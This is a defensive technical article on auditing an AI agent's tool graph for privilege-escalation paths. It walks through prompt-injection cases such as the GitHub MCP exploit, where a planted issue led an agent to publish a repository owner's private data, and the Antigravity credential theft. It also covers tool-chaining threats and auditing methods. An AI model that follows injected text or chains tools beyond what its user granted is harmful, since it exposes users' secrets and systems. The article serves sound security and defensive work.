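# Auditing data flow between an AI agent's tools for privilege escalation paths

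## How harmless tools combine into privilege escalation

A tool-graph audit is a security review that examines how data moves between an AI agent's tools. An AI agent is a language model that receives a request, then repeatedly chooses a tool and reads its output until the work is finished. A tool is a function the agent can call, with named inputs, an output and sometimes a side effect, such as sending an email or changing a file. The audit looks for sequences of two or three tools that let a stranger do something without permission, even though each tool may be safe on its own.

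### The loop and the shared context

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), a paper about which tool calls an agent has the authority to make, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent does not know which file to send until it calls a search tool and gets back a file identifier, which it copies into the sending call. The paper represents such a run as a sequence (U, c₁, O₁, …, cₜ, Oₜ), where U is the user's request, each c is a call (a tool together with its arguments), and each O is an observation (whatever the tool returned). Any call can depend on any earlier observation.

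Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which programs called servers offer tools to agents. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes it as the de facto standard. The application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop, is called the host, and a connector inside it, called the client, talks to each server. The client asks the server for its tools and receives each one's name, description and input format. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, then the client sends the call to the server and returns the result to the model.

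The Model Context Protocol relies on the model to carry data between tool calls. The *Tools* section of its specification (2026) gives a shopping cart example in which one tool creates a basket and returns its identifier, and the model must pass that identifier to the tool that adds an item. The server receives a tool name, arguments, and required metadata about the protocol version and the client. None of these fields records where an argument came from, so the server cannot tell from them whether the user typed a recipient's address or the model picked it up from a web page.

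Skills are a second way to extend an agent. Anthropic defines them as folders of instructions, scripts and resources that an agent loads when it needs them. The format's site, Agent Skills, specifies a file of instructions at the core of each folder. A skill can therefore give the model new instructions to follow and new code to run.

The request, the tool descriptions, the skill's instructions and every result end up in the model's context, the single stretch of text from which the model produces its next output. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably rank those instructions by where they came from. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting text in something the agent will read, worded so that the model follows it as an instruction. Willison, a programmer who coined the term, distinguishes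 it from jailbreaking, in which the person using a model gets it to produce an embarrassing or forbidden answer. The victim of a prompt injection is usually the user, who did nothing unusual.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no such separation to enforce. His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the system to approve it, and the model processes that sentence like any other text, using it to predict the next token. Marking the CV as data lowers the odds that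 the trick works, but he thinks it may never reduce them to zero.

### Borrowed authority

In ordinary computer security, privilege escalation means gaining a power nobody granted, as when a guest account starts acting as an administrator. With agents, an outsider who cannot call a tool can write text that the agent reads, causing the agent to call the tool instead. The call is well formed and uses genuine credentials, because the agent acts with its own authority, which is often the user's, while the outsider's permissions stay the same.

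David C relays a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. If the agent keeps more privileges than whoever wrote the text, escalation is possible.

Outside data can influence a tool call without escalating privilege. When the search result supplies the identifier of the quarterly report, it shapes the next call in a way the user wanted. If the same result also contains a line asking for a copy to go to an outside address, and the agent complies, the data has added a recipient that the user never chose. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* calls the first case runtime instantiation and the second authority expansion. It defines a violation as a call that executes although neither the user's request nor the legitimate work done so far permits it. An audit that flagged every flow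 from outside text into a tool would flag most useful agents, so auditors have to check what power each flow confers.

The pattern is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. The same directory held a file of billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

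Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority. Some came from the user who ran it and some from its licence, and the compiler had no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. The program was correct when it was written. It became incorrect when somebody else added the licence, and noticing this would have required examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, the user would have had to supply a capability for that file, which the user did not have.

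An agent is the same kind of confused deputy, with access to the user's accounts in place of the licence. But Hardy's compiler received the file name in a field meant for file names, whereas an agent receives a stranger's instructions mixed into the text of an email. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy but can only make a language model's confusion less likely and limit the damage.

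### Flows, sources and sinks

Twelve years before Hardy's paper, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning studied where data goes once a program has permission to read it. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), she observed that most access control governs immediate access to an object and ignores the paths that a collection of permissions opens up.

In her model, every object, such as a file or variable, belongs to a security class. She writes A → B when information of class A may flow into class B, and A ⊕ B for the class of anything computed from both. If a program combines a and b and stores the result in c, then class(a) ⊕ class(b) → class(c) must hold. For instance, a value computed from medical and financial records may be stored only in an object cleared for both. Under a few mild assumptions, the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a lowest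 class that both may flow into and a highest class that may flow into both.

One of those assumptions is that the relation is transitive, meaning that if A → B and B → C, then A → C. Denning argues that it would be inconsistent to let a program copy a to b and then b to c but forbid it from copying a to c, since the program can already do that in two steps. Where the relation is transitive, a sequence of operations is safe whenever each operation is safe, so a reviewer can check the steps one by one.

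She also separates explicit flows, where a program copies or computes a value, from implicit ones. The statement "if a = 0 then b := 0" doesn't copy a into b, but someone who sees b afterwards may learn something about a. Implicit flows are common in agents. For example, the content of a web page can determine which tool the agent calls next, even if none of the page's text appears in the call.

Her examples concern secrecy, but the same reasoning applies to trust. Text from strangers should not reach inputs where it can do harm. Security engineers call the place where such data enters the system a "source" and the input where it does damage a "sink". Taint tracking marks data at the source, carries the mark through every step that uses the data, and raises an alert when marked data reaches a sink. In an agent, the most common processing step is the model itself. Nobody can say exactly which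 words in the context produced a given call, so a cautious tracker has to mark everything the model writes after reading the marked text.

### The GitHub exploit of 2025

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, describes a complete case in which no tool was broken. GitHub hosts code in public and private repositories, and its official MCP server lets an agent work with them. The company set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a small Pacman game and several private ones holding personal projects and information about the owner.

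Anyone on GitHub can file an issue (a bug report or request) in a public repository. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* quotes a friendly-looking issue filed by an attacker. It praised the project, regretted that its author was not better known, and asked the reader to go through the README files of all the author's repositories and add a chapter. The repository's owner then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues. The agent read the issues, followed the attacker's request, read the owner's private repositories, and opened a pull request (a proposed change) in the public Pacman repository, where anyone could see it. The pull request revealed the name of a private project, the owner's plan to move to South America, and the owner's salary.

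| Tool's job | What the owner's account allowed | What the call did in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Read issues | Reading the public repository's issues, which anyone may write | Brought a stranger's text into the context |
| Read repository contents | Reading the owner's private repositories | Brought private facts into the same context |
| Open a pull request | Proposing changes in the owner's public repository | Published those facts |

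Every call stayed within the owner's rights. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server can reach private repositories because it works on the user's account. A user who wants help with private code would expect this access. Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub alone cannot fix the problem by patching the server.

The company sells scanners and runtime controls for this type of fault, and its published evidence is a demonstration on its own repositories with one model from 2025. The demonstration shows that the path exists and that an agent took it. How often agents take such paths still has to be measured.

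### Why a tool-by-tool review misses it

A reviewer who checked the three tools separately would have approved them all, because each does what its description says and respects the account's permissions. The Model Context Protocol's requirements also apply to each server separately: validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize outputs. A server could meet the first three perfectly and still carry out the attack. To stop it by sanitizing outputs, the server would have had to recognise a polite request in plain English as hostile.

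Denning's condition shows where the reviewer's reasoning fails. Data may flow from the private repository to the context, because the owner wants help with private code, and from the context to a public pull request, because the owner also wants help with public code. But data may not flow from the private repository to the public pull request. These rules are not transitive, so the safety of each step does not guarantee that the sequence is safe. Denning's model fixes this by letting an object's class change with its contents. Once the agent has read a private file, the context itself counts as private, and the write to the public repository fails the test. Few permission systems track the class of a model's context, and the server lacks the information to do so because it receives one call at a time. An agent may also copy private data into a public pull request with no attacker present,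 by misjudging what belongs there.

As with the licence in Hardy's example, a tool that passed review in March can become the last step of an attack in April, when somebody connects another server to the same agent. MCP encourages this mixing of tools from different origins, as Willison complains. Shen and colleagues list as one threat that individually benign tools can be chained together to steal data. For the same reason, Invariant Labs (2025) insists on examining combinations of tools, and presents an automated search for this called toxic flow analysis.

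### Three outcomes

The GitHub case ended with private data leaving the account. To steal data this way, an attacker needs a way to read secrets and a way to send them out, and the second need not look like a messaging tool. Willison notes that an image loaded from the web, or a link offered to the user to click, can carry stolen text in its address. *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* records another case from 2025, in which the firm PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny type on a web page. Google's coding tool Antigravity read the page, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out by having a browser visit a malicious site.

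Combining tools can also let an attacker run code, sometimes in fewer steps. If an agent can read web pages and run shell commands, a page with instructions that lead it to run one command may be enough, with no secret involved at the outset. Sometimes the attacker doesn't have to fool the model. Shen and colleagues cite a flaw in mcp-remote, a client package, that put a web address supplied during login straight into a command, so a malicious server could use a specially written address to execute commands on the user's machine. An agent with a shell tool can also carry outside text into a command, even when each tool works as intended.

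An attacker may also want to make a lasting change. Hardy's user destroyed a record without taking any data or running a program of his own. An agent can alter files, access permissions and bookings, and many agents can write to their own memory or settings. Changes to memory or settings deserve separate treatment because they can affect what the agent does later. A false note in memory enters the context of later sessions, when the malicious page is gone and nobody is looking for it, and an altered setting could switch off the approval prompt that would have stopped the next call.

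### Two quick tests, and what they leave out

Willison's lethal trifecta is the best-known short test for a set of tools. The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The GitHub server supplied all three by itself. An attacker can probably trick an agent that has all three into sending the data out, and Willison advises users never to combine them.

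Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta. It recommends that, until prompt injection can be reliably detected and refused, an agent have no more than two of these properties within one session: [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs, [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data, [C] it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as human approval. For example, an agent might read customers' emails and be able to delete records in a production database, but be unable to read private data or send anything. This agent passes the trifecta, which tests only for data theft, but fails the Rule of Two because the database is a sensitive system and deletion changes its state.

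Both tests take a minute and need no diagram, so they are probably the right tool for a user deciding whether to connect one more server. But they look only at the list of an agent's abilities, and a safe agent can have the same list as a dangerous one.

A list of an agent's abilities doesn't show the order in which the agent uses them. An agent that emails a private summary to the user's accountant and then reads a web page has used all three abilities, but the page cannot have influenced the email. If the agent reads the page first, the page can influence the email. Meta partly accounts for order by letting an agent browse the web and then gain access to internal systems, provided that it gives up outside communication when it does so. Meta describes the attack as a chain from [A] (untrusted input) to [B] (private data) to [C] (outside communication), but [B] can also come first, because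 private data read an hour earlier is still in the context when the malicious page arrives. Theft requires both reads to come before the send, in either order.

The inputs to each tool matter as much. Invariant Labs proposes a rule for GitHub agents that blocks a call if it names a different repository or owner from the previous call. This prevents the leak from a private repository to a public one without changing the tools or their trifecta labels, but it also blocks legitimate requests to copy a fix from one repository to another. Similarly, a mail tool that can send only to the user's own address is far less dangerous than one whose recipient the model chooses, though a checklist might record both as external communication.

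The trifecta doesn't account for guards, the checks that stop or clean a flow. In the Rule of Two, guards switch a property off. In Meta's example, an email agent loses [C] if a person approves each draft or if it can send mail only to trusted recipients. This treats a guard as either present or absent, though Meta itself warns about users who blindly confirm warnings. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before calling it, to prevent data leaks. In the GitHub case, this would have shown the user the salary. Claude Desktop did ask users to confirm each call by default, but Invariant Labs reports that many had already chosen "Always Allow".

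## Listing the tools and the authority behind each

The audit begins with a list of every tool the agent can call, because these tools are the nodes of the tool graph. For each tool, the auditor records its inputs, its output, any side effects, the stores it reads or writes, existing guards, and the account it runs under.

In this invented example, a company's support desk uses an agent with six tools, none of which has a guard. The agent reads tickets written by the public, looks up customer records, keeps notes and emails replies. It can also run the maintenance scripts that some notes contain.

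| Tool | Inputs | Output | Side effect | Store | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | Ticket number | Text written by the public | None | Tickets (reads) | Support |
| query_customers | Filter text | Private customer records | None | Customer database (reads) | Support |
| write_note | Text | Status only | Saves a note | Notes (writes) | Support |
| read_note | Note number | Text of the note | None | Notes (reads) | Support |
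| run_script | Note number | Text | Runs the note as a script | Notes (reads), plus whatever the script touches | Administrator |
| send_email | Address and text | Status only | Sends a message | None | Support |

The run_script tool takes a number that identifies a note, then executes that note with an administrator's permissions. Its input format shows only the number, so the tool looks harmless. An auditor has to know which store the tool reads and which account it uses to notice the danger, and MCP tool definitions have no field for either.

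### Finding every tool

On people's own computers, the search starts with the configuration files that list an agent's MCP servers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives the locations of these files for several common clients. Claude Desktop uses claude_desktop_config.json, Claude Code uses .claude.json in the user's home folder, and Codex, Cursor and VS Code have their own files. Many clients also read a configuration file in the project folder. The paper's detector looks only in the user's profile and misses any server that a project declares, so an auditor should also search the code repositories.

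The IT department's list will probably be incomplete. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor that measured nearly 10,000 developer environments and found that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. The vendor found that some of these servers were missing from the central inventory.

A configuration file names servers, and the auditor then has to get the list of tools from each server with tools/list, a request defined in the Model Context Protocol specification. A long list arrives in pages, so a script that fetches only the first page will miss the rest. The server may also return different tools for different credentials, for instance only those the caller has permission to use. The auditor should therefore use the agent's own credential, because a personal login may produce a shorter or longer list than the agent gets.

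Tool names are unique only within one server, so two servers can each offer a tool called "search". Server names may also clash, so the inventory should identify each server by its configuration entry. The protocol doesn't require servers to declare the format of a tool's output. If a server leaves it out, the auditor has to get it from the code or a sample call.

The inventory also has to cover tools that do not come from MCP servers. Many agents have a built-in shell or file editor, and skills can include scripts. In a post on tool annotations, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) warns that unrestrained shell access carries the same risk whether the shell comes from a server or is part of the application.

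Some servers will not start in a test environment, so the auditor has to work from their source code. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, tried to run 7,222 open-source servers designed for local use. They started 86.3% of those written in Python and 72.7% of those written for Node, a JavaScript system, but only 23.5% of those in Go and 11.9% of those in Rust.

### Checking descriptions against code

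A server's developer writes its tool descriptions, and nothing in the protocol checks them. Nor does anything check annotations, the optional hints that a developer can attach to a tool. Four of them describe behaviour: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with the outside world. The Model Context Protocol project set cautious defaults, so a client should assume that a tool without annotations can make destructive changes and interact with the outside world. Many servers omit the hints, and a dishonest developer can mark a tool as read-only when it deletes files. An auditor can safely examine a tool more closely because of a hint, but shouldn't skip a tool because of one.

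Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often descriptions and code disagree. They compared 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers with their descriptions and found a mismatch in 9.93% of cases. Their definition has two parts:

DCI(T) := (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊄ Ψ_claim)

A tool T is inconsistent if what it does (Φ) differs from its description, or if its effects on its surroundings (Ψ) include one that the description leaves out. One of their examples is a tool described as searching local files by name. In one version the code also uploads the search term to a remote server, and in another it changes the folder's permissions so that anyone can write to it.

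The most common mismatch in Shi and colleagues' data was overclaiming, where a tool's description includes something the code doesn't do. Overclaiming can make a tool graph look more dangerous than it is, but the mismatches that hide paths are undeclared functions and side effects, which by their count affect fewer than 9.93% of tools. The count comes from a language model. The researchers asked it once whether the description and code agreed and once whether they disagreed, then had it resolve any conflict between the answers. This reduces the influence of the question's wording, though the model can still misread the code both times.

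For a single deployment, the auditor can do the comparison by hand. They find the function that handles each tool's calls, follow it into any helper functions, and write down every file, database and outside address it uses, along with any checks it makes.

### The credential behind the call

*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) explains that an MCP server runs as a separate process, holds the access credentials, and carries out every operation. The model never logs in to a database or mail system itself. The server's code and credentials therefore determine what a call can do, regardless of the tool's description. A server running on a user's computer normally has all the permissions of that user's account.

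Huang and colleagues show how much this can matter with git_add, a tool in Anthropic's MCP server for the version control system Git. The tool marks files in a project for the next saved change, but its code did not check that the files were inside the project. An attacker who influenced the argument could make git_add copy a private key from elsewhere on the computer into Git's database. If the agent then called a tool that displays the pending changes, the key would appear in the output. The user approving the calls would see two ordinary Git operations. A later release fixed the fault.

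In their notation, a tool t has this kind of fault when Reach(t) ⊄ B(t; d). Reach(t) is the set of file reads and writes that an outsider can cause by influencing the tool's arguments, and B(t; d) is the set that the tool's declared purpose justifies in deployment d. The auditor can test Reach(t), but B(t; d) depends on a judgement about what the tool is for. The researchers inferred B(t; d) from launch settings, descriptions and code, and did not measure how accurate their inferences were.

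Huang and colleagues classified 4,806 servers and found that 787 (16.4%) could access files although their category had nothing to do with files. They treat this only as a reason to look closer, since a memory server, for example, has a good reason to save files. By planting fake credentials and calling tools with hostile arguments, they confirmed 150 cases in which a tool went beyond its purpose. Because they made the calls themselves, the tests show what the tools permit but not how often an attacker could get an agent to make those calls.

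The account column should therefore list everything the account can do, as well as what the tool normally does with it. In the example, read_ticket only reads tickets, but it shares the support account with query_customers, so a bug in read_ticket could expose customer records.

Some types of credential can be limited more precisely than others. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) compares several. A static API key works for whoever holds it and typically covers a whole account. OAuth, the common system for letting an application act on a user's behalf, attaches named permissions called scopes, but a scope such as email.send does not restrict the recipient or the content. If send_email uses such a scope, the inventory should note that the agent can email any address.

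*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes a deployment in which an agent investigates intruders in a cloud system. Each tool runs under its own role, which holds only the permissions the tool needs, and a table lists every tool's interface and permissions. If the support company restricted its tools this way, a bug in read_ticket could expose only tickets.

### Who delegated the power, and who wrote the text

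An account's permissions show what a tool may do, but not whose words caused the agent to call it. Surapani and colleagues track authority and the origin of content in separate graphs. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it on, from the user and the company that operates the agent, through the agent and any sub-agents it creates, to the tools. The provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow, with nodes for the user's instructions, retrieved documents, memory entries and tool outputs.

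Tools appear in both graphs. For example, the agent needs permission to read an email inbox, and strangers' messages enter the system through it. Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should consult both graphs whenever an agent calls a tool. The delegation graph determines what authority is available for the call, and the provenance graph determines whether the content that prompted the call may trigger the use of that authority.

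An audit done before any call needs both graphs for the same reason. The support company's delegation graph shows that the company gave the agent an administrator account to run maintenance scripts. That may be sensible, and the graph doesn't connect any outsider to the account. The provenance graph shows that text from public tickets enters the agent's context and may influence anything the agent writes afterwards. This is normal for a support agent, whose replies should depend on what the customer wrote. The auditor has to combine the graphs to see that a stranger's text might determine what runs under the administrator account.

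The delegation graph can also reveal a fault when nobody has planted text. Authority should narrow, or at least not grow, each time someone delegates it. If the support employee using the agent is not an administrator, run_script breaks this rule by letting them do through the agent what they could not do directly.

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and offer the two graphs as a way to organise the problem. They did not test whether auditors who use both find more faults. They recommend extending the inventory beyond credentials to include the data sources that can influence an agent's context, the sub-agents it can create, and the person accountable for it.

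### AgentFlow

When an agent's source code is available, software can do part of this work. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that reads Python code and draws a graph of the agents in it. The program supports five frameworks for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, CrewAI, OpenAI Agents SDK, LlamaIndex and Semantic Kernel.

Ordinary code analysis follows function calls and variables. But a developer often gives an agent a tool by adding it to a list, and the framework connects the tool to the agent when the program runs. The developer's code never calls the tool, so the analysis has no call to follow. Wang and colleagues wrote rules for 143 such constructs across the five frameworks.

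AgentFlow's graph has six types of node: agents, prompts, models, capabilities (tools, MCP servers and skills), memory states, and control policies such as approval steps. The same nodes appear in three subgraphs. The paper illustrates the subgraphs with a program in which one agent searches the web and can hand its work to a second agent, which sends email after a person approves.

| Subgraph | What its edges record | In the paper's program |
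|---|---|---|
| Component dependency | Which prompts, models, capabilities, memory and policies belong to which agent | The research agent has the search tool |
| Control flow | Which agent can call a tool or hand over to another agent, and through which policy | The email agent reaches the email tool through the approval step |
| Data flow | Where information can travel | Search results go to the research agent, then to the email agent |

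The data-flow subgraph has six kinds of edge. Information can pass from a prompt to an agent, from an agent to a tool as arguments, from a tool back to an agent as results, from one agent to another, and between an agent and its memory in either direction. The code doesn't show whether the model will search the web or hand its work to another agent, so AgentFlow includes every step the program permits. The graph is therefore an over-approximation, and some of its flows may never happen.

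Wang and colleagues then search the graph for prompt-to-tool risks, where text in a prompt could influence a sensitive tool. For a program P, the query is:

P2T(P) = {(p, a, c) | (p, a) ∈ R_pa, (a, c) ∈ R_ac, (a, c) ∈ E_arg}

Each result is a prompt p, an agent a and a sensitive tool c that meet three conditions. Information from p can reach a along data-flow edges (R_pa), a can reach c along control-flow edges (R_ac), and a itself supplies arguments to c (E_arg). In the paper's program, information from the research agent's prompt can reach the email agent through the handover, and the email agent supplies the email tool's arguments. If the email tool counts as sensitive, the query returns the research agent's prompt, the email agent and the email tool.

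The paper's query would return this result even though a person has to approve the email, because it doesn't exclude paths that pass through an approval step. The auditor therefore has to check each result for guards. The query also starts from prompts, whereas a tool-graph audit starts from what tools return. Someone could write a query that starts there without changing the graph, because the subgraph contains the necessary edges, from one tool to the agent and from the agent to another tool.

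The support agent's notes are a harder case because none of AgentFlow's six kinds of data-flow edge joins a tool directly to a store. If write_note and run_script use a notes database in their own code, the graph has no edge for the text that passes between them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the graph does not replace analysis of the code inside tools. An auditor would have to add the missing edge by hand, using the store column of the inventory.

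### What AgentFlow found

Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 projects from GitHub. It reported 4,357 prompt-to-tool risks in 238 of them (4.4%). In 129 of those projects the sensitive tool could send data out, in 74 it could access files, in 42 it could query a database, and in 41 it could run commands or code. Some projects had more than one kind of sensitive tool.

Two of the researchers read the source code behind 100 of the reports and judged 73 to be real. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the data could reach the tool, but AgentFlow had overstated what the tool could do. In thirteen of these, the tool only read local files. In seven, it ran read-only database queries, and in five, it was a restricted calculator that AgentFlow had mistaken for a tool that runs arbitrary code.

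Whether a read-only query is a false alarm depends on what the auditor is worried about. The support agent's query_customers changes nothing, but it puts private records into the context, and the agent could then pass them to send_email. An auditor doing a tool-graph audit would therefore want to keep at least some of the 20 reports about reading. The reports about calculators are more clearly false alarms. Which reports to keep depends on how the auditor labels each tool's power, which is a separate task from finding the tool.

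The researchers also read the code of 100 agents that had privileged tools but no reported risk, and found nine risks that AgentFlow had missed. The main causes of the misses were custom wrappers around commands or tools, tools that the program attaches while running, and unusual ways of connecting agents. Judging by the 4.4% figure, unreported agents with privileged tools may greatly outnumber reported ones. If so, nine missed risks per 100 agents could add up to a large share of the total. All of these checks were done by reading code, so the 73 confirmed reports are plausible paths that nobody has yet tried to exploit.

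The study covers programs that developers write with agent frameworks. It leaves out finished products, such as the coding agent Claude Code, and low-code builders such as Dify. For these, the auditor has to rely on configuration files, tool lists and whatever server code is available.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components and their versions. Companies already use these lists to check quickly whether their software includes a library with a newly discovered flaw. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an Agent Bill of Materials that would also list models and their training data, system prompts, initial memory, and MCP servers. Its sample entry for a file server includes permissions to read one folder and write to another. The Agent Bill of Materials is still a concept,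 with no agreed standard or working tool.

*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) describes a version closer to what a tool-graph audit needs. It lists each tool's description and parameters, marks the high-risk ones, and records whether the tool is a source or a sink and where validation or approval happens. Both proposals could give an auditor a useful starting point, but someone still has to check each permission written in a bill of materials against the actual credential.

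Existing products mostly list components without connecting them. Wang and colleagues compared AgentFlow with three of them on a sample of 100 projects. Trusera's tool produced 3,615 entries, mostly models and software packages, none of them agents or tools. Drako's tool listed 971 components, including agents and tools, but didn't show which tool belonged to which agent. Cisco's tool found 141 components and 22 relationships. AgentFlow failed on two projects and listed 2,295 components and 1,008 relationships. These counts do not show how many entries were correct, and the products had different aims. The relationships still matter to an auditor because, if the support company had five agents, a list that included run_script but not the agent it belonged to would not show which of them could use the administrator account.

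### AgentSecGraph

A graph of the whole program can still leave out details that decide whether a particular tool is dangerous. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) describes three example tools that contain the same line of code for running a command. In the first, the agent supplies the command. In the second, the program overwrites the agent's input with a fixed value before running it. The third accepts the agent's input but appears to check it against an allowlist. A search for dangerous operations would report all three the same way.

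Cui's program, AgentSecGraph, therefore builds a small graph around each sensitive operation o and summarises it in seven parts:

C(o) = ⟨R, S, D, T, P, G, E⟩

Seven items describe each operation: its relevance to the agent (R), the source of its input (S), evidence that the source can influence the operation (D), evidence that data crosses a trust boundary (T), the privileges involved (P), possible guards (G), and the type of effect (E). A trust boundary is a point where data from a less trusted place reaches a more powerful one. Cui labels the connections with phrases such as "may guard" because finding a check in the code does not prove that the check works.

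Cui ran the program on 67 repositories and found 23,866 sensitive operations. It recovered evidence that an input could influence the operation in 41.15% of cases, and evidence of a possible guard in 12.88%. The program found evidence of influence for 84.14% of file writes but only 11.28% of calls to external tools, which matter most for connections between an agent's tools. In the exported totals, evidence of trust boundaries had the same count as evidence of influence, so Cui reports a single figure for both. The study therefore does not show how well the program recognises trust boundaries separately.

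In a smaller set of tests, Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours from 13 repositories under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and the other 20 did not qualify because of protections or limits on use. The sample is too small and selective to give a general rate of exploitable operations, but it suggests that an inventory without a guard column would produce many false alarms.

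In another test, Cui compared the full graph with two reduced versions of it on nine cases. The full graph retained 91.1% of the relevant security information, against 40.0% for a simplified dependency graph and 20.0% for the bare operation. The simplified graph showed none of the five known guards because Cui had removed guard information to create it. AgentFlow keeps control policies as nodes, so this test is weak evidence of how the two programs would perform against each other. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

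The account column is the hardest to fill automatically. AgentSecGraph can represent privileges, but it recovered no explicit evidence of them in any of the 23,866 cases, and it does not infer which account a deployed program will use. That information is usually outside the source code. For run_script, the auditor would have to find the credential in the server's deployment settings, then look up that account's permissions in the company's access control system.

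## Labelling tools by trust, secrecy and power

The account column shows how much damage run_script could do, but not whether an outsider's text can reach it. Before searching for routes that text could take, the auditor labels every tool for trust, secrecy and power. The trust label records whether an outsider can write any of the text the tool returns. The secrecy label records whether the output includes private data. The power label records whether a call can run code, change state (such as files, records or settings) or send data out.

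A tool is an entry point if its output may contain text from someone the user doesn't trust, because a prompt injection can get into the agent's context there. Power labels need more judgement. A privileged action is a call whose effect an outsider is not permitted to cause. A customer who files a ticket is entitled to a reply, so an email from the support agent is not always privileged, but one containing somebody else's records is. The label on send_email therefore means only that the tool can send data out. The auditor works out what data can arrive with the call before deciding whether a path abuses that power.

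One tool may need several labels. A tool that reads an inbox returns strangers' text and private correspondence in the same call. A shell tool can download a web page, read a private file and upload it somewhere, so it needs every label. A single risk score would hide whether a tool brings in untrusted text, exposes secrets or acts on the world, and the path search depends on that difference.

### Stores take the trust of their least trusted writer

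A tool that reads from a store can return anything that anyone has put there. The auditor therefore gives the store the lowest trust of anyone who can write to it:

trust(s) = min { trust(w) : w can write to s }

Secrecy works the other way round, so a store is as secret as the most private data that can end up in it. This matches Denning's rule for combining data of different classes.

The writers may include people and programs that have nothing to do with the agent, such as customers using a web form. They also include the agent itself. As in taint tracking, the auditor treats anything the agent writes after reading a ticket as if the ticket's author had written it.

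Labels therefore depend on one another, so the auditor needs more than one pass. In the first pass, the auditor marks the tools that obviously return outsiders' text as untrusted. In the next, the auditor lowers the trust of every store the agent can write to, and then of every tool that reads those stores. The auditor repeats this until a pass changes nothing. The process must end because each pass can only lower trust and the number of tools and stores is finite.

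The rule is sometimes too strict. If write_note accepted only a ticket number and one of four status codes, an attacker's sentence could not get through, and read_note could keep a trusted label. In the example, write_note accepts any text, so read_note cannot keep that label.

### The support agent's labels

| Tool | Can an outsider write its output? | Does it return private data? | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
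| read_ticket | Yes | Yes, if customers include personal details | None |
| query_customers | No | Yes | None |
| write_note | No | No | Changes state |
| read_note | Yes, through saved ticket text | Yes, through saved customer records | None |
| run_script | Yes, if the script prints such text | Yes, if the script prints such data | Runs code, and so can change state and send data out |
| send_email | No | No | Sends data out |

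The read_note tool is an entry point for outsiders' text, because the agent can copy part of a ticket into a note and an agent that reads the note later will take in the same text. A reviewer would probably miss this when labelling the tool, since the support desk thinks of notes as its own writing and the public cannot open the notes database.

The "No" for query_customers rests on the assumption that only staff can edit customer records. If customers could type their own names into an online form, an attacker could put an instruction in the name field, and query_customers would become an entry point too. The inventory lists only the agent's tools, so it wouldn't show such a form. The auditor has to ask whoever runs the database who can edit the records.

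The power label for run_script assumes that the network does not stop scripts from sending data out.

### What MCP annotations leave out

An auditor can quickly label six tools by hand, but with hundreds will look for existing labels. MCP annotations are the obvious candidates, though they are poorly suited to labelling trust, secrecy and power. The read-only and destructive hints partly indicate a tool's power. The open-world hint, which marks a tool that deals with outside entities, is relevant to trust, but no hint covers secrecy.

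An annotation can mislead even when the developer is honest. The developer of read_ticket could reasonably mark it as read-only and closed-world, because it changes nothing and reads a database that the company owns, but the public wrote the text in it. The Model Context Protocol project acknowledges that "external" may mean outside the company network in one deployment and outside the local machine in another. It advises treating whatever counts as external for a tool as a possible source of untrusted content.

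Dishonest annotations are the more familiar worry. The Model Context Protocol project explained in March 2026 that its specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, the project's reference page for Java programmers, states more bluntly that clients should "never make tool use decisions based on ToolAnnotations received from untrusted servers". When the project first discussed the idea, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. As a compromise, the project called every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. A company that runs its own servers can reasonably give the hints more weight than someone who has installed a stranger's server.

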